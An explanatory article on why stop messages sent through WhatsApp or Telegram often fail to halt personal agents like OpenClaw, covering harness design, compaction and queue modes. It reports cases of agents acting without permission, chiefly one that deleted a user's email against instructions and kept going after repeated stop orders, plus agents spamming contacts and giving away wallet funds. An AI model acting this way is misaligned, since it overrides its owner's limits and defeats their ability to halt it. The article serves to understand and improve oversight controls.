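# Why stop commands sent over chat apps fail to halt running personal agents

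## How does a chat message reach an agent running on a home computer?

A personal agent is a program that uses a language model to act for one person, with access to that person's accounts, files and devices. It can search a mailbox, run commands on a computer, operate a web browser and write to other people. Many owners keep theirs on a computer at home and direct it from a phone through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar app. If the agent starts to do damage, the owner types "stop" in the same chat because it is the closest control to hand, but sometimes the agent carries on. Much of the reason lies in the route the message takes from the phone to the program, and in what the program is doing when the message arrives.

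The best-known personal agent is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's revision history. The first version, dated 24 November 2025, was called Warelay and described as a "WhatsApp Relay". The name OpenClaw dates from 30 January 2026. The project therefore began as a link to a chat app, and the assistant was built around it later. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026, with code from 933 contributors by the project's own count, and Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) list a further release on 10 November. "Claw" has become a loose name for all programs of this kind. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes much the same arrangement for an agent named Hermes,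 which connects to more than 20 messaging platforms.

An agent can answer messages and start scheduled jobs only while its computer is awake, so a small machine that never sleeps is appealing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, bought a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop, in February 2026 to try out such agents, and heard in the shop that Mac minis were "selling like hotcakes". Other owners use a Raspberry Pi, which is smaller and cheaper, or a rented server. It is unclear how many of these machines are in homes. Charlton (2026), in *Apple Caught Off Guard by AI Demand for Mac Mini and Mac Studio*, relayed a report that attributed that summer's unexpected demand to businesses.

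On the home machine, the agent can do much of what its owner can. According to OpenClaw's introductory page from early 2026, commands in the owner's own conversation run by default directly on the host computer, with full access. The installer also sets the program up as a background service, so it keeps running when no window is open. The owner may be away from home at the time, with a phone but no way to reach the computer's power switch.

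### From the phone to the gateway

In one use that OpenClaw suggests for version 2.0, the agent's owner gets a message from their brother asking which iPad the owner bought for their father. Instead of searching old email for the receipt, the owner tells the agent about the message and asks it to find the answer and send it to the brother. Suppose the owner types this request into WhatsApp.

A WhatsApp message goes from the phone to WhatsApp's servers, not directly to the home computer. The servers forward it to the devices signed in to the receiving account and hold it for any device that is offline. If the home computer has lost its internet connection, the message stays on the servers.

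A long-running process on the home computer, called the gateway, keeps the connections to the chat companies open. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Gateway architecture*, each computer runs a single gateway, and nothing else on that computer opens a WhatsApp session. The gateway signs in to WhatsApp as a linked device, much as a desktop browser does, and to Telegram as a bot. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces the next steps through the source code. A small adapter for each chat app collects the incoming message, checks the sender against a list of permitted people, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it to the gateway's command queue.

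Each adapter also translates messages into one standard format, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw. The rest of the software then works the same way whichever app the owner uses. This is convenient for programmers and owners, but *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies autonomous agents, identifies a weakness in sending instructions through channels built for people to talk to each other, not for controlling machines. An ordinary chat message carries no mark of urgency, so "Stop" leaves the phone in the same form as a question about an iPad, and the software at home has to tell the two apart.

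### From the session to the model

The gateway assigns each message to a session, which consists of a stored conversation history and its settings. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one shared session, so an owner can begin a task on WhatsApp and continue it on Telegram. Each group chat has its own session, and every scheduled job starts in a new one. So when a scheduled job goes wrong, a message the owner types into the usual chat arrives in a different session from the one where the job is running.

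The message then goes to the harness, the ordinary software that sends requests to the model, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) explains that a language model by itself only produces text, so another program has to turn that text into actions. In the March 2026 version of OpenClaw that *ASTELD* examines, the harness and gateway are parts of the same process, so the program that receives the owner's messages also runs the agent's commands.

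Before it contacts the model, the harness assembles everything the model will read. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* stresses that the model has no access to the owner's history or to any tool unless the harness includes it. In OpenClaw, the harness includes standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and skills, the earlier conversation and the new message. It then sends all this to the model, which in most set-ups runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though an owner with strong enough hardware can run one at home. The request about the iPad has now travelled from the phone to WhatsApp, then to the house, and then to the model's provider.

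### The agent loop

The model can respond with text for the owner or with a tool call, which specifies one action for the harness to carry out, such as running a shell command. For the iPad question, the first response will probably be a tool call to search the mailbox for "iPad receipt". The harness runs the search on the home computer and sends the model a new request with the results added. The next response may be a tool call to open one of the emails, and the harness returns its text. The model then responds with a tool call to send the brother a message with the name of the iPad. The harness sends the message and reports success. Finally, the model writes a short answer to the owner, with no tool call, and the harness delivers it to the chat.

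This cycle is the agent loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent: the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. A run is everything the agent does from the message that starts work until it hands back control. Joshi and some other writers call this a "turn".

The model reads only what the harness includes in a request to the model, and no such request is in progress while a tool is running. A message that arrives during a long mailbox search therefore cannot influence the model until the search ends and the harness sends the next request with the message in it. The harness also carries out every action. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", which the harness may grant or refuse. The harness can therefore end a run without the model's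 agreement, provided that it receives an instruction to do so.

Joshi's catalogue of 30 decisions that a harness builder must make has separate entries for Stops and for messages that arrive while the agent is working. After a Stop, the harness should start no new tool and send no new request. When a message arrives, the harness is only required to deliver it once. A "stop" typed into a chat app arrives as a message, so some software has to treat it as a Stop before the stronger rule applies.

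According to the *Agent loop* page of OpenClaw's documentation, a run has a default limit of 48 hours for each attempt with a given model. If an attempt fails and the harness switches to a backup model, the clock starts again. When a program asks the gateway to start a run, the gateway immediately replies with an identification number and the time of acceptance, before there is any result. If the program then waits for the result, it stops waiting after 30 seconds by default, but the run continues. Closing the chat app or switching off the phone also has no effect on the agent.

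### Compaction

A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run can fill it because every tool result is added to the conversation. The harness usually handles this through compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction* documentation, this normally begins when the conversation fills about three-quarters of the window. The full history remains on disk, but from then on the model works from the summary and the recent messages, which are left unchanged.

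A summary can omit an instruction that the owner still relies on. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds "Don't act until I tell you to". Compaction drops that condition, and when the user later tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. Summer Yue, whose case the next section describes, blamed compaction for the loss of a similar instruction about her own inbox. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions with programming agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, and what to leave alone, six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Recent messages survive compaction, so a "stop" sent a moment ago is fairly safe, but a restriction from the beginning of the conversation can be lost, and that loss may be why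 the owner has to send "stop".

### What a "delivered" mark proves

On WhatsApp, one grey tick beside a "stop" message means that it has reached the company's servers, and two mean that it has reached a device on the receiving account. That device may be the phone that holds the agent's account, so two ticks can appear even if the gateway at home is down. On Telegram, a single tick means that the message has reached Telegram's servers. A "delivered" mark is evidence that a device or server received the text, but not that the agent has read it or acted on it. Even a "read" mark is weak reassurance, because a program can mark a message as read without passing it to a model.

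In OpenClaw, the word "typing" can appear at the top of the chat before the agent has read the message. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue* documentation, the gateway turns on the typing indicator as soon as a message enters the queue, in any app that supports one, while the message waits its turn. The developers did this to make the chat feel responsive. Because the indicator comes from the agent's side, someone trying to halt a deletion may think the agent has read the order and is composing a reply, when the text has not yet reached the model.

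A stop message can come to nothing at four places along this route:

- The message may wait, in the queue or for the end of a tool call, while the run it was meant to halt continues.
- The harness may fail to recognise the text as a command and pass it to the model like any other remark.
- The model may read the request and go on asking for tool calls.
- Work that the harness has already started, such as a shell command or a second agent, may continue after the run itself has ended.

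## What happened when owners tried to stop their agents by message?

The best-documented failure happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 23 February 2026 she posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had rapidly deleted email from her inbox and that she "couldn't stop it from my phone". She attached screenshots of the chat and answered questions in the replies. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, the post had close to 10 million views by early March, and speakers were debating it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

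### The Yue incident

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. For weeks she had let it sort what she called a toy inbox, a test mailbox with nothing important in it, and it had done well enough that she trusted it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she added her personal inbox. She asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

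Willison, who reposted her account the same day, described the screenshots. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. The chat was filling with notices marked "Exec", each showing a command that the agent was running on the Mac mini. One command searched the inbox for up to 20 messages with gog, a command-line program for Google accounts. Another began with the line "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and excluded only emails on a keep list.

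Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02. More commands from the agent appeared. One included the line "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it", and another line described a loop that would run until no old mail was left. At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". Only Yue's messages have reported times, and the order of the commands comes from Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*.

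The agent's lines were probably comments in its shell commands, though Landymore presents them as answers to Yue, which makes the exchange look like open defiance. Willison says each line starts with a hash sign, which marks a comment that the computer skips when it runs a shell script. The model wrote the comments as part of its tool calls, and the harness copied the whole text into the chat. Neither Willison nor Landymore reports a reply to any of the four messages Yue sent in those minutes.

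She then ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* prints a later message in which she told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host". She also asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. The agent's reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It admitted to trashing and archiving hundreds of emails without showing her a plan, and said it had saved a new rule to its memory: show the plan, get approval, then act.

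The number of emails the agent removed is uncertain. The figure closest to the event, "hundreds", comes from text that the model generated and includes archived emails as well as trashed ones. TechBriefly reported more than 200, IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported "thousands", and Tom's Hardware said the agent wiped the entire inbox. None of the three explains where its figure came from. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records only an attempt to delete. Archived email is not lost, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover most of what the agent removed. The press accounts do not mention whether she did.

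### Why the deletion began

Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that her real inbox was "too huge" and that the resulting summary lost her original instruction. Her account is plausible, since other users have lost instructions in the same way, but neither the summary nor a log of the session is public. The agent's "Yes, I remember" is poor evidence either way, though it seems to contradict her account. Yue's question had just restated the rule, so the model could have agreed without having kept the original message.

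A missing "don't action" doesn't fully explain the deletions, because the rest of Yue's instruction asked only for suggestions. The summary must have lost or blurred that part too. The detail from Tom's Hardware may explain why. If the agent was already archiving mail in other accounts, a summary could have recorded the whole job as clearing out old mail and listed the new inbox with the others. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, suggests instead that the agent may have gone back to what it used to do in the toy inbox.

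Yue was unsure about part of the cause. When another user suggested that standing instructions to "be proactive" were responsible, she replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her adding, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet."

That doubt disappeared as the story spread. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and states as fact that compression pushed safety constraints out of the system prompt, causing the agent to delete an entire inbox. But the system prompt holds the agent's standing instructions, and Yue had given hers in the chat, where it was subject to compaction. Tom's Hardware points out that a rule in the agent's memory file would have survived.

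### Why the stop messages failed

Lost instructions explain why Yue needed to stop the agent, but not why she couldn't stop it from her phone. Many accounts conflate the two. The AI Incident Database entry, for example, describes the loss of the instruction as "reportedly forcing her to terminate" the agent at the Mac mini. But "Do not do that" makes sense without any earlier rule, and since compaction spares recent messages, it should not have removed texts a minute or two old.

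The screenshots show new commands after "Stop don't do anything", so the harness had not ended the run. The agent did not answer Yue's ordinary question at 6:00, which may mean that her texts were still queued. However, a model that has read a question can also respond with another tool call and no text. The note about looping suggests that at least one command contained a loop, which could have kept trashing email without any further request to the model. The screenshots therefore fit several explanations, and more than one may be true. The messages may have been waiting in the queue, the harness may not have recognised them, the model may have read them and carried on, or a command already running may have continued.

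Other users on X blamed her wording. PC Gamer reproduces a reply telling Yue that if she had "just said 'stop'", the agent would have aborted, meaning the harness would have cancelled the run without involving the model. The same user advised sending the word several times if several tasks were queued. PC Gamer noticed that Yue had tried variations but never "stop" alone. All three of her wordings are now on the list of stop phrases in OpenClaw's help pages, but her version may not have recognised them.

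Several missing facts would narrow this down:

| Not public | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The version of OpenClaw she was running | Whether the harness could recognise any of her three orders as a command to abort |
| Her queue mode, the setting for messages that arrive during a run | Whether her texts had to wait for the run to end or could join it between tool calls |
| The rest of the chat | Whether she sent a plain "stop" at some other moment, and whether the agent ever answered her |
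| The session log | Which requests to the model included her texts, and what the model produced next |
| The time at which she killed the processes | How long the agent continued after her first order, and so how much a working stop would have saved |

The log would be the most useful, because it could show directly whether the model had received her orders. OpenClaw keeps the full history of a session on disk, so the log was probably on Yue's Mac mini. The model's name would also help, because a weak model might be more likely to read an order and continue. One Slashdot commenter asked which model it was, pointing out that many people run weak ones on their own hardware.

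The chat app is also slightly uncertain. Landymore reports that Yue used a direct message on WhatsApp, while Willison writes only "WhatsApp or similar". The app matters less than the other facts because OpenClaw's adapters pass messages from every app into the same queue. Knowing which app she used would mainly help to check whether her texts reached the Mac mini at all. The agent's notices were reaching her phone, so the connection was working in at least one direction.

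PC Gamer also raised the possibility that none of it was real, and several Slashdot commenters suspected a publicity stunt, but none of them offered evidence. Yue did get a lot of attention, but much of it was ridicule, and she called her own part a "rookie mistake". The commands in her screenshots are specific and consistent with how OpenClaw works. The incident probably happened roughly as she described, but her account of the cause is best treated as a guess because she had not finished investigating.

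### Other reported cases

Reports of OpenClaw agents acting without permission are easier to find than reports of anyone trying to stop one. The Daily Star puts Yue's case beside that of Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina whose story Bloomberg published on 4 February 2026 as *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*. Boyd had set up OpenClaw at the end of January to send him a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. The full text, which appears in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), does not mention whether Boyd tried to stop the agent by message or how the messages stopped. It reports only that he later changed OpenClaw's code to add his own security patches. His case is good evidence that an agent can do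 a lot of unwanted work quickly, but it provides no evidence about stop messages.

The same gap appears in a user report that *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) quotes in its survey of OpenClaw's security problems. After the user connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Access control failures were the survey's largest category, at 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified. But the category also covers exposed gateways and weak passwords, so the figure does not measure how often agents run out of control. Landymore mentions a costlier case, in which an OpenAI researcher claimed to have lost $450,000 when his OpenClaw agent gave all the tokens in its crypto wallet to a stranger who had begged for money. Landymore reports no attempt to stop that agent either.

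Further first-hand reports of failed stops come from programming tools. Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu, a user of Google's Antigravity, described the problem on Google's developer forum under the title *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*. While the agent was running a terminal command, the user found no working way to cancel it or give the agent a new command until it finished or timed out. A typed request such as "please stop previous process" stayed pending, with the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet". A reply recommended restarting the whole application to kill the processes, or waiting for a time limit, which is 30 seconds by default.

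Users of Cursor, another programming tool, reported that the stop button itself failed. According to the thread *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, pressing Stop at such a moment "no longer" stopped the agent. The reply called this a known issue that the team was working to fix, and linked to a similar thread about an agent that ignored both the stop button and requests to stop in the chat. As workarounds, it suggested closing the terminal by hand, restarting Cursor or, as a last resort, starting a new chat.

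Neither tool receives its orders through WhatsApp or Telegram, so these reports don't show how chat adapters work or how OpenClaw recognises a command. They are still relevant to the agent loop. In Antigravity and Cursor, as in OpenClaw, a harness runs commands for a model, and both complaints concern a stop that arrived while a terminal command was unfinished. The Antigravity report is a clear first-hand example of a typed message waiting for a tool to finish. Better wording cannot be the whole remedy, because the agent in the Cursor report continued even after a button press, which leaves no doubt about what the user wants. The remedies in these reports apply less well to personal agents, because a programmer at the keyboard can close a terminal or restart an application in seconds, while the owner of a personal agent may have only a phone.

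The record therefore contains only one detailed account of a personal agent that continued after its owner sent it stop orders through a chat app, and the press coverage adds no second witness. The AI Incident Database entry rests on a single Business Insider article. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, is an AI-generated summary of news reports. Owners also have little reason to post about a stop that worked, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often stop messages fail. Yue's agent was running software that was then about three months old. Earlier that month, Steinberger had told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that OpenClaw was "simply not done yet" and that things were "moving quite fast", so her experience is weak evidence of how the program behaves today.

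## Why does a new message wait while the agent is working?

An owner can send messages while the agent is working, so the harness needs a rule for handling them. It could start a second run beside the first, cancel the first, show the new message to the model at the next opportunity, or hold the message until the work is done. OpenClaw doesn't allow a second run in the same session, and has a setting for choosing among the other options. Most of them involve some delay, which is harmless for a question about an iPad but may be too long for "please stop deleting".

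### One run per session

OpenClaw keeps a queue of incoming messages for each session and starts one run at a time from it. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, two runs at once would compete for the same session files, logs and terminal input. The session's history is also the model's record of the work so far, so if two runs wrote to it together, the next request to the model could mix parts of both jobs. Both runs might also try to move the same email or edit the same file.

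Joshi says harness builders should test for two programs writing to the same history, and gives two ways to prevent it. A program can create a lock file with its process number and start time, or hold a lease with an expiry time that it checks at every write. OpenClaw added "single-writer session locks" in January 2026, according to its changelog. Cost and rate limits are also reasons to take messages in turn. Every run makes paid requests to a model, and several runs at once are more likely to exceed the provider's rate limit.

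The rule applies within a session, and different sessions can run in parallel. By default, OpenClaw allowed four such runs at once in May 2026 and at least eight by November. A scheduled job has its own session, so a message meant to stop it may start a new run in the owner's usual chat without waiting, while the job continues.

When a person is waiting for a run, OpenClaw's queue gives it a head start of up to 30 seconds over background jobs. This affects only the order in which waiting runs start and never interrupts a run in progress.

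### Every tool call needs a result

The harness also can't insert new text just anywhere in the conversation. Each tool call in a model's response has an ID, and the harness has to return a result with the same ID to the model provider's interface before the conversation can continue. Joshi turns this into a rule that every harness must keep exactly one result for each call, matched by ID and stored in the order of the calls.

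OpenClaw has had bugs in which calls and their results did not match up. The January changelog describes a fix for "orphan" results, which had lost the calls they belonged to and caused failures with Anthropic-compatible interfaces. Another fix removed duplicate results, which had blocked sessions after the harness retried a request.

New text can enter a run only at a model boundary, which is the point between the end of one set of tool calls and the next request to the model. If a response contains three calls, each to delete one email, and the owner's message "please stop deleting" arrives after the first has finished, sending it to the model immediately would leave the other two calls without results. The harness therefore completes all three calls before it adds the message and sends the next request.

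However, the harness can satisfy the pairing rule without letting every tool finish, because a result can also state that a tool failed, stopped early or never started. When OpenClaw skips a call, it writes the stand-in result "Skipped to process an incoming message." This completes the pair and gives the model an accurate record of what happened. Waiting for the running tool is therefore a design choice, since a harness could in principle cancel a deletion halfway, record that as the result and pass the owner's message to the model at once.

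### OpenClaw's four queue modes

OpenClaw had six queue modes for ordinary messages in May 2026, and its November documentation lists four.

In followup mode, the message waits in a queue until the current run ends. OpenClaw then starts a new run with the message as its prompt. Three waiting messages produce three runs, one after another.

In collect mode, messages wait in the same way, but OpenClaw then combines them into one prompt and starts a single run. It combines only messages that have the same route, permissions and settings. On Telegram and Discord, collect behaves like followup, because OpenClaw tracks the delivery of each message from those apps separately.

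Steer mode adds the message to the current run at the next model boundary, where the model reads it along with the latest tool results. The run continues and any tool call in progress finishes, but OpenClaw may skip calls that haven't started. If the run cannot accept new text, for example because it is carrying out a compaction the owner asked for, the message waits for the run to end.

Interrupt mode aborts the current run and starts a new one with the newest message as its prompt. It is the only one of the four modes that cancels the run, and it does so for any message, whether "please stop deleting" or "thanks".

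An owner can set the mode for one session by sending a command such as "/queue interrupt" as a separate message. Otherwise OpenClaw uses the setting for that chat app, falling back to the general setting and then the default.

Three further settings control the queue:

- The debounce is a short quiet period, half a second by default, in which OpenClaw waits for further messages before it starts a run from the queue. It allows for people who send one thought in several pieces. For a message that has already waited a minute, it adds nothing noticeable.
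- The cap is the number of messages that can wait in one session, 20 by default.
- The drop rule applies when the queue is full. By default OpenClaw removes the oldest messages and keeps short summaries of them, which it later gives to the model. It can also discard the oldest without a summary, or reject the newest.

Rejecting the newest message when 20 are already waiting is a bad rule for stop requests, because OpenClaw would reject the stop request itself. On Telegram and Discord, it would normally not tell the sender. One owner is unlikely to have that many messages waiting, but a busy group chat might.

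### How the default changed

Many owners probably never touch the queue mode, so the default matters most. OpenClaw changed it twice in about four months.

| Documented from | Default mode | Effect on a WhatsApp message sent during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Interrupt on WhatsApp and Telegram | OpenClaw aborts the run and starts a new one |
| 3 January 2026 | Collect in every app | The message waits for the run to end |
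| 29 April 2026 | Steer in every app | The message joins the run at the next model boundary |

The first row comes from a copy of OpenClaw's documentation dated 26 December 2025. Discord and the program's own web chat had a different default then, an early form of steering. A later copy shows a date beside each line, and the line that makes collect the default everywhere dates from 3 January. The last change comes from the release notes for version 2026.4.29 from OpenClaw (2026), which list steer as the new default for messages that arrive during a run. changelogs.info's *OpenClaw Changelog Guide* (2026) dates that version to 29 April.

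In the notes *streaming and queue mode*, from OpenClaw Optimization, a user describes using collect mode. A message sent while the agent was working through eight consecutive tool calls started a new run only after all the work was done. The user complained that they couldn't say "stop, do this instead" and have the agent stop. The notes' remedy was to switch to steer mode.

Summer Yue's inbox incident happened in February 2026, between the second and third rows of the table. Unless she had changed the setting, her messages were probably handled under collect, and any that the harness didn't recognise as a command would have waited until the deletions ended. Under the default that OpenClaw documented two months earlier, even her ordinary question at 6:00 would have aborted the run.

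The developers said they chose steer to keep the current run responsive without starting a second one. OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw v2026.4.29* (2026), a guide to the release, compares the result to working with a colleague, since the owner can change their mind halfway, add a file or explain what "latest" means. These examples all correct work that should continue, and none is an order to stop.

### How steering works now

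The meaning of "steer" has changed between versions. In January 2026, according to that month's documentation, a steered message cancelled the tool calls that had not yet started. Under the slower arrangement described in the May edition of OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness ran every call in the model's latest response before it added the message. By November, according to the same document, the harness could again skip some calls.

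Whether the harness can skip tool calls depends on how they run. A model can ask for several calls in one response, and the harness either runs them one after another or launches them together.

When the calls run one after another, OpenClaw checks for new messages before every call except the first. If a message is waiting, the call in progress finishes, and OpenClaw skips the calls that haven't started. It then gives the model the real results, the stand-in results for the skipped calls and the owner's message, in that order.

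When the calls run in parallel, OpenClaw starts them all together and never skips any. The message waits until the last call finishes.

Because OpenClaw doesn't check for new messages before the first call, a message can arrive before an action begins and still fail to prevent it. Suppose the owner writes "please stop deleting" while the model is composing a response that contains five deletions. If the calls run one after another, the first deletion goes ahead and OpenClaw skips the other four. If they run in parallel, all five go ahead. The developers say this design avoids discarding a plan the model has just made before any of it has run.

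A steered message has no deadline by default, so if a tool runs for longer than two minutes, the message stays in the queue until the tool ends. Problems at the model provider can also delay it. If a request to the model fails while the message is waiting, OpenClaw retries the original work first and handles the owner's message in a separate run afterwards. Although the owner may have expected an outage to help, it turns steering into followup.

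OpenClaw offers a way to shorten the wait, but the documentation describes it only for the Control UI, the program's own control page. A "Send now" link appears there below a waiting message. Clicking it interrupts any running tools that support interruption, then gives the model the message without ending the run. If the tool is an ordinary shell command on the home computer, OpenClaw waits for the command's process to shut down before giving the model the message. The link isn't available for commands the agent has deliberately put in the background. An owner typing in WhatsApp doesn't have this link.

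Users also can tell little from the chat about which kind of wait their message is in. OpenClaw sends no notice when steering fails and a message falls back to the queue. Its documentation warns that a typed request to stop, whether queued or steered, "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

These details apply to OpenClaw's built-in agent loop. An owner can instead have OpenClaw pass the work to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which runs its own loop. OpenClaw then collects messages until none has arrived for half a second and sends them to Codex together. Codex reads them at its own model boundaries, and OpenClaw adds no way to skip individual calls.

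### How long "please stop deleting" would wait

Suppose an inbox holds 600 emails, and an agent has wrongly begun to trash all of them. Two seconds after the first deletion, "please stop deleting" reaches the gateway. The harness treats it as an ordinary message, and the model stops as soon as it reads the message.

In the first version, the agent works in many short tool calls, each of which trashes ten emails in 1.5 seconds. The model takes five seconds to produce each response and requests ten calls at a time, which run one after another. If nobody intervenes, the agent clears the inbox in six sets of calls, and the run ends after 120 seconds with a report to the owner.

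In the second version, the model writes one shell command that loops over the whole inbox at the same speed. The command finishes after 90 seconds, and the run ends after 95.

| Queue mode | Short calls: wait | Short calls: emails trashed | One loop: wait | One loop: emails trashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followup | 118 seconds | 600 | 93 seconds | 600 |
| Collect | 118 seconds | 600 | 93 seconds | 600 |
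| Steer | 1 second | 20 | 88 seconds | 600 |
| Interrupt | Almost none | About 13 | Almost none | About 13, if the abort also kills the command |

Followup and collect give the same result because the owner sent only one message. In both, the model does not read "please stop deleting" until there is nothing left to delete.

Steering works very well with the short calls. The message arrives a third of the way through the second call. That call finishes at three seconds, OpenClaw skips the other eight, and the next request to the model includes the owner's message. Under the rules of May 2026, all ten calls would have run first, the wait would have been 13 seconds, and 100 emails would have gone.

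If the ten calls in each set ran in parallel instead, the first set would finish after 1.5 seconds, and the message would arrive while the model was generating its second response. OpenClaw would then run the whole second set before passing the message to the model, six seconds after it arrived. By then, 200 emails would be in the trash.

With the single loop, steering fails completely. The harness handles the whole loop as one tool call, so there are no later calls to skip and no model boundary until the loop ends. The message reaches the model 88 seconds after it was sent, when every email has gone. The Antigravity user's typed request waited in a similar way while a terminal command ran.

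The loop is also more efficient, because it needs one set of instructions from the model instead of six and finishes sooner. But it leaves no point at which a steering message can get through while it runs. Yue's screenshots, as Willison described them, included a command of roughly this type. If that command did most of the deleting, even today's default might not have helped her.

Interrupt is the only mode that does well in both versions. An abort ends the run, but it may not end a command already running on the computer, and the last figure in the table depends on whether it does.

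### What other harnesses do

PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents that people can run as chat bots, has three similar modes. According to its documentation, it queues messages by default and processes them in order after the current task. Interrupt is optional, and steering is experimental and currently falls back to the queue. PraisonAI can tell the owner that a message has arrived and will be handled next. But unless the builder turns on a feature called run control, even the bot's own /stop command waits behind the task it was supposed to cancel.

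Like OpenClaw, Replit, a service for building software in a browser, makes steering the default and queueing an option, according to its *Steer or queue follow-up messages*. Its queue appears above the chat box, where the user can edit, delete or reorder waiting messages, or press "Steer now" to move one into the current work. A separate Stop button interrupts the agent. Replit users can therefore see that a message hasn't been read and stop the agent without sending another, whereas a WhatsApp conversation has no room for a separate queue or a Stop button.

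OpenPaw is closer to OpenClaw as it stood in early 2026. OpenPaw's *queue system* defaults to collect mode, with a one-second pause to gather messages. Its steer mode checks for waiting messages while tools are running.

*Nexus* (2026), a paper on running agents across servers and personal devices, calls steering "cooperative". The program doing the work accepts or rejects a new instruction at a safe point, such as the gap between two actions. Steering doesn't interrupt an action on a device or undo its effects. After applying or rejecting an instruction, the program must acknowledge it so the sender learns the outcome. An unused instruction does not become a new task later, although it normally would in OpenClaw.

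Joshi describes the same choice in general terms. A harness can queue a message for the next run, which is simple but means "the model learns late". It can add the message at the next step, which requires a suitable boundary. Or it can refuse messages while a run is closing, so the person has to resend them. In each case, Joshi requires every message to reach the model in exactly one request, appear in exactly one place on the screen and survive a restart of the harness. Faults typically involve a message that arrives just as the run closes, a late message that gets two answers or a steered message that arrives during compaction.

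These requirements protect messages from loss and duplication, but they don't limit the wait. A harness that delivers "please stop deleting" once, after the last email has been deleted, satisfies all three. A message that survives a restart may still have to wait, because after an orderly restart OpenClaw resumes the interrupted run first and then handles the messages it had already accepted, in order. The evidence behind the requirements is also narrow. Joshi tested the first and third only on Joshi's own harness, and left them out when later checking that harness against the full list.

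### Why not cancel on every message?

Interrupt mode does much better than the other defaults in the worked example because the example's only message is a request to stop. Most messages that people send during a run are probably additions or corrections, and cancelling is the wrong response to those, so choosing another default isn't necessarily careless.

In an ordinary case from OpenPaw's documentation, a user sends "Here's what I need", "First, update the docs" and "Then run the tests" within half a second. If every message cancelled the current run, the second message would cancel the run started by the first, and the third would cancel the run started by the second. Collect mode combines the three messages into one request.

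Interrupting a longer task can discard more work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's programming agent, includes an exercise in which the user asks, partway through a research task, for the findings in a different order. A steered message can change the order and leave the research intact. An interruption discards the rest of the current work, wastes tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and makes the model repeat some of its reasoning. The guide tells users to interrupt only if the agent crosses a boundary they have set. Cancelling a job can also leave it partly done, such as when only half the files in a folder have been moved.

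The case for queueing is based on common experience, not on a count of how often people send additions and how often they send stop requests. Cancelling when the owner only wanted to add something usually wastes a few minutes and some money. Waiting when the owner wanted the agent to stop can do far more harm, such as the loss of an inbox.

In any single queue mode, the harness treats "also check the spam folder" and "please stop deleting" alike, so it will handle one of them badly. An owner can switch the session to interrupt mode before a risky job and back to steer mode afterwards, but this requires knowing in advance which job will go wrong. To handle both, OpenClaw leaves ordinary messages to the queue mode and gives recognised stop commands a separate path that cancels the run without waiting for the model.

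## When does the software treat "stop" as a command?

OpenClaw's gateway compares each incoming message with a short list of abort phrases before queuing it. If the whole text matches one of them, the harness cancels the run itself, without passing the message to the model. "Stop" is on the list and can end a run within moments, but "please stop deleting" is not, so it waits in the queue like any other message.

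The gateway checks that the sender is allowed to give commands, tidies the text and looks for it on the list of recognised commands. If it finds a match, it sends an abort signal to the run in progress in that session. It also clears the session's queue of waiting messages and stops any sub-agents, which are agents that the first one started to do part of the job. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* states that commands beginning with a slash, such as /stop, also "bypass queue + model" when they come from permitted senders.

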